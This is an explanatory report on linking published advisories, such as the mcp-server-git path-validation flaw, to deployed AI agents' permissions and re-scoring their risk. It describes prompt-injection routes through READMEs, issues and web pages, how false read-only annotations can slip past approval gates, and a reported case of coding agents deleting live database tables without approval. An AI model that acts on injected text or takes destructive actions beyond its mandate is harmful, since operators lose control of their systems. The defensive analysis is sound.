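# Linking published security advisories to the permissions of deployed AI agents, and re-scoring their risk

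## Advisories, agents and the question that joins them

A security advisory is a published record of a flaw in a named product or software package. It usually gives the affected versions, a severity score and a fix. Security teams compare advisories with the software they run and install the corrected versions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, for example by reading files, editing code or calling services on a network. Agents depend on ordinary software components, which also have flaws.

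When several agents use a component with a flaw, the possible harm differs from agent to agent. One may be able to read a single folder, while another can change a company's live systems. Some operators therefore keep a risk rating, either a score or a tier, for each deployed agent. Re-scoring means computing that rating again because an advisory or the deployment has changed. A new advisory makes re-scoring a practical problem for these operators, since it describes the component but not the agents built on it.

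### From private report to public advisory

A flaw published in December 2025 affected mcp-server-git, a package that gives language models tools to read, search and manipulate Git repositories (The Hacker News, 2026). Git is the program most software teams use to track changes to their code, and a repository is one project's files together with their history. An operator can start the package with a setting meant to confine it to one repository, but the affected versions did not check that later requests stayed inside that repository.

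GitHub's guide *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* describes how disclosure normally proceeds. A researcher privately reports a flaw to the maintainers, the people responsible for the code, who then develop and check a fix. Full details become public once the maintainers have acknowledged the problem and, ideally, released the fix. Sometimes there is a further delay to give users time to install it.

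Here the process took almost six months, according to the timeline in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* by the security firm Cyata. Cyata reported the missing check to Anthropic, the AI company behind the package, on 24 June 2025. The next day the report received the status "informative", a label for reports that call for no immediate action. Cyata sent further findings in a second report on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December. Until then, anyone running the package had the flaw, and there was no advisory for them to act on. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

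The public record of such a flaw combines several systems. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, in this case CVE-2025-68145, lets everyone refer to the same flaw by one number. The CVE Program authorises organisations, including GitHub, to assign these numbers. The CVE Program's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) shows that GitHub reserved the number on 15 December and published the record two days later.

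A GitHub Security Advisory is a notice about a security flaw that a project's maintainers publish through GitHub. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* explains that maintainers draft the notice in private and can fix the code in a private copy before releasing both. GitHub then reviews the notice, adds it to a searchable database and may automatically alert repositories that depend on the affected package. This process can take up to 72 hours. The alerts go to repository owners, but an agent that starts the package from its own settings file may have no such repository, and its operator would then have to learn of the flaw some other way.

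The flaw also has a type and a severity score. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of mistake, whereas a CVE identifier refers to one flaw in one product. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. This flaw belongs to CWE-22, the failure to keep a file path inside a permitted directory. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and GitHub gave the flaw 6.4, in the Medium band.

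The published records differ on which version first fixed the flaw. The CVE record lists 2025.12.17. GitHub's advisory of the same title, *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), lists 2025.12.18 in its revision of 20 December. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) still listed the earlier version in *CVE-2025-68145 Detail* after a modification in April 2026. A scanner that finds version 2025.12.17 would therefore report a flaw or no flaw depending on which record it uses. On 20 January, about a month after the advisory, SiliconANGLE (2026) carried Cyata's explanation of how an attacker could reach the package through an AI assistant.

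### The parts of a deployed agent

*The Vulnerability With No CVE*, a position paper by Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) at the firm Bluebear Security, lists most of the relevant parts of a coding agent, including the model, the program around it, and the agent's tools, credentials and approval settings. The model reads and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself and can only write a request to do so.

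The surrounding program, which engineers often call the harness, carries out those requests. It sends the model its instructions and the task material, receives the model's request to use a tool, calls the tool, and returns the result. The cycle repeats until the model indicates that the task is done. In a code review, the model might request the differences between two versions of a file, read the result, request a second file, and then write a comment.

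Many of the tools come from tool servers, which are programs that provide tools for an agent to call. Most of these servers, including mcp-server-git, use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An agent may also load skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of work, sometimes with small programs attached. An agent's credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. A coding agent often inherits its credentials from the developer whose machine it runs on.

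An approval gate blocks an action until a person approves it or a policy allows it. A grant is anything an operator has allowed an agent to use, such as a tool, file path, access scope, credential or network route. Effective authority, a term from Salomon and colleagues, is what the agent can cause given its combined tools, credentials, reach and enforced controls. A missing approval gate may matter little if the agent can reach nothing of value.

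Salomon and colleagues describe a case from their own work in which the combination mattered and no software flaw was involved. Three developers had switched off approvals for individual commands because the constant confirmations slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials that could reach live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. Nobody lost data, because the tables were temporary ones that the developer had just created and meant to rebuild. However, no control would have stopped the same command against an important table. The firm has not released the underlying records, and the case is not evidence of how common such arrangements are. It does show how an agent can gain extensive effective authority from settings that each seemed convenient.

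Prompt injection also affects who can exploit a flaw. It is text from outside that the model treats as an instruction. A model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart, so it may act on a sentence in a web page that is addressed to AI assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* lists three places where an attacker could put such text to trigger the Git server flaws: a project's README file, a web page, and an issue (a user's report of a problem with the software). The attacker needs no password and no access to the machine. Anyone whose writing the agent reads can therefore try, though not every attempt succeeds, because models and their safeguards differ.

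### Two agents that share a server

Two invented agents illustrate the comparison. Agent R reviews pull requests (proposed code changes) in one repository. It uses the Git server and runs in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. Agent D, a developer's assistant, has the same Git server and a filesystem server, which offers tools for working with files outside Git. It also holds a cloud deployment token, a credential for launching software on rented servers.

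| | Agent R | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Reviews pull requests in one repository | Assists a developer |
| Tool servers | Git (mcp-server-git) | Git (mcp-server-git) and filesystem |
| Credentials | None, in a container | Cloud deployment token |
| Text from outside | Pull requests | Public issues |
| Approval gates | A person approves every write | None |

Both agents read text that other people have written, so prompt injection can reach both. If an injected instruction leads Agent R to attempt a change, a person sees the request before anything happens. Agent D has no such check, and it holds a credential that works beyond the machine.

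The second tool server also affects the risk. Cyata's researchers, whom TechRadar quotes, called Git and filesystem access a "toxic combination", although each server might look safe alone. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the flaws Cyata found let an attacker run code when both servers were present. Assessing the Git server alone would miss this difference between R and D.

### Severity, risk rating and repair priority

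People who discuss vulnerabilities often use "risk" for three different things: how severe a flaw is, how exposed a particular system is, and how urgent a repair is.

A severity score describes the flaw itself, so every organisation that reads the record sees the same 6.4. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The score also depends on the version of CVSS used. The Hacker News reports that another flaw in the same Git server scores 8.8 under version 3 and 6.5 under version 4, so its severity is High under one version and Medium under the other.

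A risk rating, by contrast, applies to one deployed agent. An advisory can change the rating but does not create it. Even with no advisories, Agent D would deserve a higher rating than Agent R because of its token, its exposure to public issues and its lack of approvals.

The priority of a repair task determines how soon a team does it. Priority depends partly on the flaw's severity and on whether attackers already use the flaw. The day after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added an assessment to the CVE record to help teams set priorities. It listed no known exploitation, an attack that someone could automate, and a partial technical impact. Priority also depends on the time and effort a repair takes. A team might update Agent R before Agent D simply because restarting a container takes a minute, and that order would not indicate which agent is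 more dangerous.

The flaw's severity, the agent's rating and the priority of the update can change separately. If the operator removes the deployment token from Agent D, the agent's rating should fall while the flaw's severity stays the same. If attacks are reported, the update moves up the queue, but the flaw's base score remains 6.4. Once the operator installs the corrected server, Agent D's rating returns to its earlier level, which was already high because the agent has the token and runs without approvals.

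### Which rating should move

Suppose the advisory for the Git server comes out and both agents run an affected version. Which agent's risk rating should change, by how much, and based on what data?

The simplest rule would make the change in rating depend only on the flaw's severity. If *s* is the severity score and the change is *f*(*s*), then Agent R and Agent D both receive *f*(6.4), whatever function the operator picks. Choosing the severity score more carefully does not help, because the rule still uses only a single number for the flaw and nothing that distinguishes the agents.

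The score for this flaw depends on assumptions about the systems behind the server. Its detailed values assign no harm to the server itself and all of it to other systems that an attacker could affect through the server. Those systems are exactly what differs between R and D. CVSS has a set of values that an organisation can use to adapt a score to its own circumstances, but NVD does not supply them, so the organisation has to work them out itself.

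An operator might instead multiply the severity by the agent's existing rating, so that the more powerful agent's rating always changes more. This can give the wrong answer even for R and D, where it seems sensible. The flaw defeats a setting that confines the server to one repository. If Agent D's operator never used that setting, Agent D could already work on every repository within the server's reach. The flaw then adds nothing to what Agent D can do, and its rating should stay at its existing high level. Agent R's operator may well have used the setting. If the container holds only the repository under review, the flaw exposes no others. If somebody has left a second, confidential repository in the same container, Agent R can now read it, and the approval gate does not prevent this because it covers only writes. Agent R's rating should then rise, even though it is the better-protected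 agent.

The advisory contains none of the facts that decide between these cases. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a record to identify at least one affected product, but not to describe how anyone has deployed it. The operator would need a deployment record, that is, an inventory entry for each running agent that lists its components and versions, grants, sources of input and controls. For the Git server flaw, that record would have to include the setting the server started with and the other repositories it could reach.

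## What an advisory records, and which exposures never get one

An operator who keeps deployment records still has to match them to advisories. A program can do part of the matching if the advisory lists the names and versions of the agent's components. A person has to do the rest, and some exposures have no advisory.

### The fields of one record

Two machine-readable records describe the Git server flaw. The CVE Program publishes one, and GitHub publishes the other in the OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) format, a common layout for flaws in open-source packages. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps a copy of GitHub's record, *GHSA-j22h-9j4x-23w5* (2025). GitHub's record names the package as mcp-server-git on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The version range starts at "0" and ends at 2025.12.18, so every release before that one is affected. An operator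 can compare these values with the packages installed for Agent R and Agent D to learn whether each agent runs the affected code, but not which of the server's tools each agent may call.

The CVE Program record identifies the same software less precisely. Its vendor field contains "modelcontextprotocol" and its product field contains "servers", the name of a repository that holds a collection of tool servers. The package name appears only in the title and the description, so a program that reads only the product fields cannot tell which server has the flaw.

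The weakness class, CWE-22, indicates that a limit on file paths failed. This is a useful hint about which grants to check, but the class covers quite different flaws. Debian's *CVE-2025-68143* describes another CWE-22 flaw in the Git server, in a tool for creating new repositories. The tool accepted any location that the server process could reach, and the server's other Git tools could then work on that location too. The maintainers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25. The flaw was unrelated to the setting that confines the server to one repository. Even if Agent D's operator never used that setting, the flaw may give the agent access through Git to folders that were not repositories before.

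Their severity vectors are also almost identical. A CVSS vector is the string of coded answers used to calculate the score. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-68143*, the vector for the creation tool differs from the December flaw's in only one answer, the effect on the availability of other systems.

Some of the answers could be mistaken for descriptions of the agent's permissions. "Privileges required: none" means that an attacker needs no account or access rights before the attack, whereas the agent's own rights may be extensive. "User interaction: passive" means that a person has to play some limited part, but that person need not be someone who approves the agent's actions. GitHub also recorded that the attack has no special requirements, although the flaw matters only where an operator has used the repository setting. This need not be an error, since a severity score describes a system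 that has the flaw, but the vector therefore omits the condition that distinguishes one deployment from another.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, rated the December flaw more severe than GitHub did. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists NIST's score as 9.1 (Critical) under CVSS version 3.1 and GitHub's as 6.4 (Medium) under version 4.0. The change of version accounts for part of the gap, but the two bodies also entered different facts. NIST recorded that no user has to take part. It also recorded that the harm stays within the scope of the flawed component, whereas GitHub placed all of the harm on other systems. An operator who wants to know whether a person must act before the attack takes effect therefore finds two conflicting public answers, neither of which covers the operator's own approval gate.

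The free text is the most informative part of the record. It names the repository setting and the missing check, and adds that tool calls could reach other repositories "accessible to the server process". A reader can infer the precondition (the operator used the setting) and the limit of the effect (whatever the process can reach). Neither has its own field, so a person or a program that interprets prose has to extract them.

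| Field | Content for the Git server flaw | Question about permissions that it helps to answer | What the operator must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package and version range | mcp-server-git before 2025.12.18 | Does the agent run the affected code? | Which tools the agent may call |
| Weakness class | CWE-22 | What kind of limit failed? | Whether the operator relied on that limit |
| Attack values in the vector | Over a network, no privileges, passive user | What does an attacker need beforehand? | Whose text the agent reads |
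| Impact values in the vector | High for confidentiality and integrity of other systems | Can the attacker read, change or interrupt? | Which systems the agent can reach, and with which credentials |
| Free text | Server ignores the repository limit on later requests | Which setting matters, and how far does the effect extend? | Whether the setting was on, and what else the process could reach |

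An advisory has no field for an agent's credentials, input sources or approval gates. A supplier can add a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement about whether its own product is affected, as Red Hat did for one product in this case, but this also describes a product rather than a deployed agent.

### Product identifiers

An operator with hundreds of agents needs a program to do the first comparison, which works only if the advisory and the inventory use the same identifier. Two kinds of identifier are common.

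NVD identifies products by Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) names, which give a vendor, a product and a version in a fixed order. GCVE lists the Git server's vendor as "lfprojects" and its product as "model_context_protocol_servers". The vendor name probably refers to the Linux Foundation, since MCP passed to the foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported. The package therefore has three names in public records: its PyPI name, the repository name in the CVE record and the CPE name. The CPE name also covers the entire collection of servers, so a match on that name alone cannot distinguish the Git server from the filesystem server that Agent D also runs.

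NVD's own entry is also inconsistent about the first fixed version. The description gives 2025.12.17, but the version range attached to the CPE name includes that version among those affected.

A package URL identifies software by its registry, its name there and its version. For one release of the Git server it would be `pkg:pypi/mcp-server-git@2025.9.25`. GitHub's record already contains the registry and name, so it is easy to match to a package URL. The CVE record is harder to match. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), an automatic conversion of the CVE record, marks the CVE Program's version range as unresolved. It lists the affected versions as labels from the shared repository, including several for TypeScript servers, although the Git server is a Python package. None of the labels uses the date format of the package's own releases. An operator who matches package names and versions would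 do better to start from GitHub's record.

Better identifiers would not help when the operator does not know which version of an agent component is running. With a hosted tool server, the provider runs the software and the operator has only an address and an account. The provider may not publish a version number and may fix a flaw without announcing it. A remote server's tools and their descriptions can also change after the operator has approved them, and the changed tools may do harmful things that the original ones did not. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists this among its threats.

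Local installations can have unknown versions too. *MCP STDIO Command Injection*, a page by the security vendor PolicyLayer, reproduces an example settings entry that starts the filesystem server. The entry contains the package name and the folder to share, but no version. The launcher runs whichever release it downloads or already has in its cache, so two machines with identical settings may run different releases. If Agent D's operator uses such an entry, they cannot tell from the settings file whether the agent runs an affected version, and would have to record the version each time the server starts.

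Skills present a similar problem. An operator may copy a folder of instructions and scripts from someone's repository, and the copy has no registry name and often no version number. The operator could record a digital fingerprint of the files, but an advisory that lists a package name and version range gives nothing to compare it with.

The Security Interest Group of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has taken up part of this problem. Its scope includes server identity, in particular the requirements for confirming that a server is genuine before a client sends it a request. Such a check would establish which server an agent is talking to, but an operator would still need the server's version to match it to an advisory.

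### A study of 295 advisories

The Git server records are one example, and their gaps could be peculiar to a new project. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined the 295 GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that contained keywords such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". These advisories covered 133 packages.

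The researchers read the documentation of all 133 packages, because a keyword in an advisory does not prove that the package has much to do with language models. They judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, existed mainly to run or coordinate language models. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools, such as databases, that often appear in language-model systems. The remaining 33, with 35 advisories, had little connection to language models.

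The coding mistakes were familiar, and the researchers found no new class of mistake specific to language models. The full set covered 99 CWE classes. The most frequent were those that let an attacker run code or commands, along with the unsafe loading of untrusted data. CWE-22, the class of the Git server flaw, appeared 18 times. About one in five of the entries in their count of fixes had no corrected version to install when the researchers collected the data.

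The advisories had no structured field to show that a model was involved. An operator could sort them by registry, severity or fix status, but could not select the flaws that an attacker might trigger through text that a model reads. The researchers had to identify those flaws by hand. One example is a flaw in spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software. Its advisory correctly classifies the flaw as code injection, but that class does not show that the attack runs through prompt templates and text that the model generates.

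To describe such routes, Shifat and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 advisories from the 260 in the first two groups. Two of the researchers independently labelled each advisory with one or more categories from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks from a software security non-profit. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled their differences by discussion.

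| Label | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 |
| Excessive Agency | 20 |
| Prompt Injection | 18 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 |

Thirty-seven advisories received several labels. Supply Chain and Excessive Agency occurred together 12 times, and seven advisories combined Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency. In one of those seven, an attacker's text influences the arguments a model passes to a tool, and the software fails to check them before they reach a component that can run commands. An outsider could reach the Git server through Agent D by a similar route.

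The study's limits affect how an operator could use these numbers. The keyword search may have missed advisories that never mention language models, and it brought in some that only touch on them. The study left out flaws that vendors published elsewhere and flaws nobody has disclosed. The labels involve judgement, as Shifat and colleagues acknowledge. Supply Chain is an especially broad category because it covers risks from any compromised or flawed dependency, and nearly every package is a dependency of something. The sample of 100 leaves the shares uncertain by several percentage points.

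The label Excessive Agency needs particular care in re-scoring because the researchers assigned it after reading the advisory and considering what the package does, without examining running agents. If the Git server flaw received this label, it would apply equally to Agent R and Agent D. A new advisory field for the model's involvement would help an operator find the relevant flaws sooner, but the operator would still have to get each agent's permissions from their own records.

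### NIST's decision to complete fewer records

Many scanners take product names and severity scores from NVD, whose staff have long added them to CVE records after publication, a process NIST calls enrichment. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer try to enrich every record. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST fell behind even though it enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year.

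NVD still lists every CVE. Records that do not meet the new criteria now receive the status "Lowest Priority", and NIST does not schedule them for immediate enrichment. Flaws known to have been exploited keep their priority. NIST also moved its backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, and NIST will take up requests as its resources allow.

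For agent operators, the most direct effect is on identifiers. A scanner that searches by CPE name will not match a record that lacks one, even when the affected package is installed. The result looks the same as if the package had no flaw. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some CVEs with a high potential impact. These could well include flaws in little-known tool servers, since the criteria favour software whose flaws would have widespread effects. Operators who match on package names lose less, because GitHub's advisories list the package and its affected version range without relying on NIST.

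Scores also become less complete, because NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted a CVE has already provided one. The Git server flaw has scores of 6.4 and 9.1, so an operator can at least see that the inputs are uncertain. Later flaws will often have only one score, or possibly none if the submitting organisation gave none and the record has low priority. A re-scoring system that treats a missing score as zero would leave the agent's rating unchanged without justification.

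NIST has also stopped reanalysing every enriched record after a modification. It now reanalyses a record only when it knows of a change that materially affects the data it added. This matters for flaws like the one in the Git server, where the records disagreed about which version fixed it.

### OX Security and Anthropic on MCP's local command interface

Some exposures never get a record because the people responsible for the software do not accept that there is a flaw. Their policies for vulnerability reports can exclude whole repositories. An undated copy of Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes the servers in the Git server's repository as educational examples and states that the repository is not eligible for vulnerability reports, although the Git server still received advisories.

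A larger dispute, between the security firm OX Security and Anthropic, became public in April 2026. It concerns stdio, the method MCP uses to connect to a tool server on the same machine. The client starts the server by running a command from the client's configuration, and the two then exchange messages through the server's standard input and output. Anyone who can change that command can run programs of their choice on the machine, with the client's permissions.

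OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports a critical vulnerability in the design of MCP that every project built on Anthropic's official development kits inherits. The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a program that lets users configure their own tool servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, a command that a user supplied there ran on the host even if no tool server started. OX reports that it executed commands on six live commercial platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to the affected projects.

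OX asked Anthropic to change the development kits so that they run only commands from an approved list or a declared manifest. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that OX also proposed isolating the commands and requiring developers to opt in explicitly to a "dangerous mode". The firm argues that a single change at the source would protect many projects. Their developers are not security specialists, and it says they can't all be expected to find the problem themselves.

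Anthropic replied that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability, because a user has to explicitly permit the change to the configuration file. It later revised its security guidance to recommend caution with stdio and to make developers responsible for securing their code. Other companies gave similar replies. According to *Ox Security Report*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, replied that application developers must check input from untrusted sources. The maintainers of FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, pointed out that stdio is meant to start programs.

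According to a copy of the Model Context Protocol project's security page, a client that starts a server already has full control over it, and a malicious server can already run code because someone has chosen to run it. The development kit therefore does not protect either from the other, and "stdio transport is not a sandbox". Operators who run a server with reduced rights have to enforce that separation themselves. A report is still in scope if an attacker can reach the affected code over a remote connection or can escape from a sandbox.

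Both sides agree that the client runs the command it receives, but they disagree about who should control where the command comes from. Anthropic's argument is persuasive when developers edit a settings file on their own machine and have a real chance to refuse a change. It is weaker when a web application accepts the command from a visitor, because nobody responsible for the machine approves the command. But the application's developers decided to accept commands from visitors, and that decision can be treated as a flaw in their application.

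The CVE identifiers in OX's own report follow this second view. Each belongs to a product built on MCP, such as LiteLLM or DocsGPT, not to the protocol or the development kits. The report lists ten entries and marks three as patched, although one identifier appears twice, for two different products. OX also states that, of the code editors it examined, only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. This counts against Anthropic's answer for Windsurf but supports it for the other editors.

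Some of the numbers need caution. OX Security counts more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count does not measure how many deployments let an outsider influence the command. PolicyLayer describes roughly 200,000 servers as "publicly reachable", a stronger claim than OX makes. Both companies have a commercial interest, and OX announced its findings together with new product features for detecting the problem.

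The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lends some support to the idea that some MCP risks have no patch. It discusses agents that call new tools while running, or that accept each other's output without checking it, and advises against treating these as isolated problems to fix at one endpoint. This advice is about system design in general, so it does not settle whether Anthropic should change stdio.

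The development kits therefore have no advisory, affected range or corrected version for this behaviour. A matching program will find LiteLLM if it is installed, but it will not flag an in-house application with the same weakness. Agents R and D both start their Git server locally, so their operators would have to check who can alter the start command. Agent D itself could alter it if its filesystem server can write to the settings file. An injected instruction could then lead Agent D to change the command, and no person would see the change first.

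### Agent-specific catalogues

Several groups have made their own lists of agent weaknesses, and most of these lists contain categories. Examples include the OWASP list that Shifat and colleagues used and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which numbers its threat categories up to MCP-T12. MCP-T9 covers failures in the design of trust boundaries and privileges, and MCP-T11 covers failures in the supply chain and lifecycle.

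These categories give security teams a shared vocabulary and could serve as a checklist for reviewing an agent. Like CWE classes, they are limited because they have no affected package or version. An operator can ask whether Agent D shows an MCP-T9 weakness, and it probably does, but no new publication will prompt the operator to ask.

Less formal catalogues of individual flaws also exist. *MCP Security*, a documentation page from the small software project llmist, refers readers to one called the Vulnerable MCP project. Informal accounts can be uncertain, as the same page presents CVE-2026-30623 as a flaw in all four official MCP development kits, whereas OX's report assigns that number to LiteLLM alone. An operator who followed llmist would raise the rating of nearly every agent with a local tool server, while one who followed OX would look only for LiteLLM. The operator should check the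 product field in the CVE record before automating either response.

### The agentic posture vulnerability

The categories describe kinds of weakness, and the catalogues of individual flaws describe software. Salomon and colleagues propose a record for a weakness in one organisation's own agents, which they call an agentic posture vulnerability. By posture they mean the lasting combination of an agent's tools, credentials, reach and controls. A deployed agent has such a vulnerability when all four of these conditions hold:

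1. The combination that makes the effect possible lasts beyond a single event.
2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the operator has approved or routinely expects.
3. The agent can reach an effect with serious consequences.
4. That effect goes beyond the agent's mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to attribute and reconstruct it.

The mandate is the documented basis for what the agent may do in a task. It can include the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and approved exceptions. If this evidence neither supports nor contradicts an action, the proposal treats the action as unknown and calls for a review.

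Defects in a product's approval gates get ordinary advisories. Salomon and colleagues mention CVE-2025-55284, which affected the confirmation step in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic issued a corrected version. An operator who switches confirmations off creates a similar exposure, but it gets no advisory because no product is defective. Salomon and colleagues intend their proposal for this second situation.

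The case of the deleted tables is an example. The agents' actions were authorised and harmless, so the organisation did not treat them as incidents. But the disabled approvals and the access to live databases persisted from one task to the next, debugging was ordinary work, and nothing would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table. All four conditions therefore held before either agent deleted anything. The proposal sets out a minimum record with eight fields and fills them in for this case approximately as follows.

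| Field | Content for the deleted tables |
|---|---|
| Identity and class | Development agents can change the structure of live databases without a check |
| Exposure window and scope | Three developers' agents, for as long as disabled approvals and live access coexisted |
| Mandate basis | Authorised debugging, and whether anyone explicitly requested changes to live tables |
| Effective authority and gap | Inherited credentials reached live tables, with no gate to separate temporary from critical ones |
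| Evidence | Agent settings, session and database logs, the later review and the two deletions |
| Owner and disposition | Named owners, who fix the exposure or accept it for a fixed period |
| Remediation | Read-only access by default, temporary extra rights, and authorisation before structural changes |
| Closure evidence | New tests that show the change is blocked or gated on every affected agent |

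Agent D would probably qualify on the day its operator deploys it, because it reads public issues and can use its cloud token without approval. Agent R probably would not, because a person approves every write. The word "required" in the fourth condition is open to dispute, though. An operator who has decided that deployments need no approval could argue that no required check is missing. Whether the agent qualifies would then depend on the mandate, which may be incomplete. Salomon and colleagues accept that the boundary is partly a matter of judgement and that an agent's effective authority can be hard to list in full.

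The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. It consists of established guidance and field observations by Bluebear Security, where the paper's authors work. The paper offers no validated score and presents its main claims as hypotheses to test. One is that a model based on the whole posture would match experts' risk rankings more closely than a model based on a single setting. Bluebear develops security technology for coding agents and could benefit if companies adopted such records. The paper discloses this and does not evaluate any commercial product.

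The minimum record would hold much of the information about permissions that advisories lack, but it has no field for package names or versions. When the Git server advisory appeared, a security team could not have found Agent D's record by searching for mcp-server-git, even if the record was complete, unless someone had happened to include the package in the evidence. The team would need a separate list of each agent's components, linked to that agent's record.

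## What an agent is permitted to do: declared, granted and effective

A list of components would show a security team that Agent D runs the Git server, but not what Agent D may do with it. Declared permissions, granted permissions and effective authority can differ. Declared permissions are what the author of a tool or skill says about it, for instance that it only reads files. Granted permissions are what the operator allows, and effective authority is what the agent can actually cause.

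| | Agent R | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Git tools that read, search and change repositories | The same Git tools, and tools for working with other files |
| Granted | One repository, with a person's approval for every write | Both tool servers and a cloud deployment token, without approvals |
| Effective | Reads what the Git server can reach in the container, and changes only what a person approves | Changes files and launches software on rented servers, possibly because of text in a public issue |

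The Git server's declarations come with the package, so they are the same for both agents. A team that compared only the tool descriptions would notice Agent D's filesystem server but miss the token and the lack of approvals.

The three layers can also differ for a single tool. Suppose Agent D's operator adds a tool that lists the services running on the rented servers. Its author accurately labels it read-only. The tool needs a credential to request the list from the cloud provider, so the operator gives it the deployment token that Agent D already holds. The tool's declared permission is read-only, and the operator meant to grant only read access, but the token also allows it to launch software.

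If the tool's code is correct, calling it changes nothing. The token's permissions matter if the code has a flaw, or if the agent can use the token in another way, as Agent D can. The operator should therefore record that Agent D can launch software, whatever the new tool's label. A separate read-only token would fix the problem for the new tool, because the cloud provider would refuse a launch request even if the tool's code sent one.

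A grant can also exceed what the agent can do. Agent R's operator might allow a tool that sends changes to a remote repository. If the repository requires a login, it will reject the request because Agent R has no credentials, and an inventory of grants would overstate Agent R's authority. If someone later put a credential into the container, Agent R would gain that authority even though its list of tools stayed the same.

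### Stated limits and enforced limits

Developers and operators record an agent's permissions in several places. Some of these entries only describe what the agent should do. An entry is enforced when a program other than the model refuses actions that go beyond it.

| Where the permission is | Who writes it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description and annotations | Author of the tool server | Nothing, although the client may use them to decide when to ask a person |
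| Access scope | Whoever authorises the token | The server that receives the token |
| Agent settings file | Operator | The harness, for actions that pass through it |
| Sandbox rule | Operator | The operating system or container software |
| Cloud role | Administrator of the cloud account | The cloud provider, on each request |

An MCP tool server sends a list of its tools to the client, the part of the agent's software that connects to servers. Each tool has a unique name and metadata that describe its schema, such as the form of its inputs, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that since the July 2026 revision, this list no longer varies between connections. An operator can therefore save a copy and compare later lists with it.

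The server's author can add four annotations to a tool, according to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026). `readOnlyHint` indicates that the tool changes nothing, `destructiveHint` that its changes may destroy something, `idempotentHint` that a client can safely repeat a call, and `openWorldHint` that the tool deals with outside entities. If an annotation is missing, the client should assume the riskier value. However, many servers omit the annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they follow these defaults.

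A client may skip confirmation for a tool annotated as read-only, so a dishonest server could bypass the approval gate by putting that annotation on a tool that deletes files. The protocol therefore requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it could not trust. The compromise let each client decide how much weight to give annotations. Most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust, so an operator who installs one has usually also agreed, perhaps unknowingly, to believe its annotations.

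Annotations describe one tool at a time, but the danger often comes from a combination of tools. The same post discusses the "lethal trifecta", the developer Simon Willison's name for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Agent D probably has all three, since it reads public issues, can open private files and could launch software that sends data elsewhere. Accurate annotations on each tool would not record this combination. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that data cannot leave.

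Access scopes, which are named permissions that limit a token, are stronger. One example is `read:jira-work` in Atlassian's *RFC-137-A*, a proposal for packaging skills on the company's platform. The identity vendor WorkOS explains that an MCP server must reject any token not issued for that server. If a token lacks the scope for a call, the server can return the error "insufficient_scope", and the client can then request more permissions mid-task. An agent may therefore have wider scopes on the day an advisory is published than it started with.

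A client can also begin with more permissions than it needs. Under a Model Context Protocol draft, clients should request the scopes listed in the server's first refusal. If the refusal lists none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is meant to be the minimum for basic functions, but if the server publishes all its scopes, the client will request them all.

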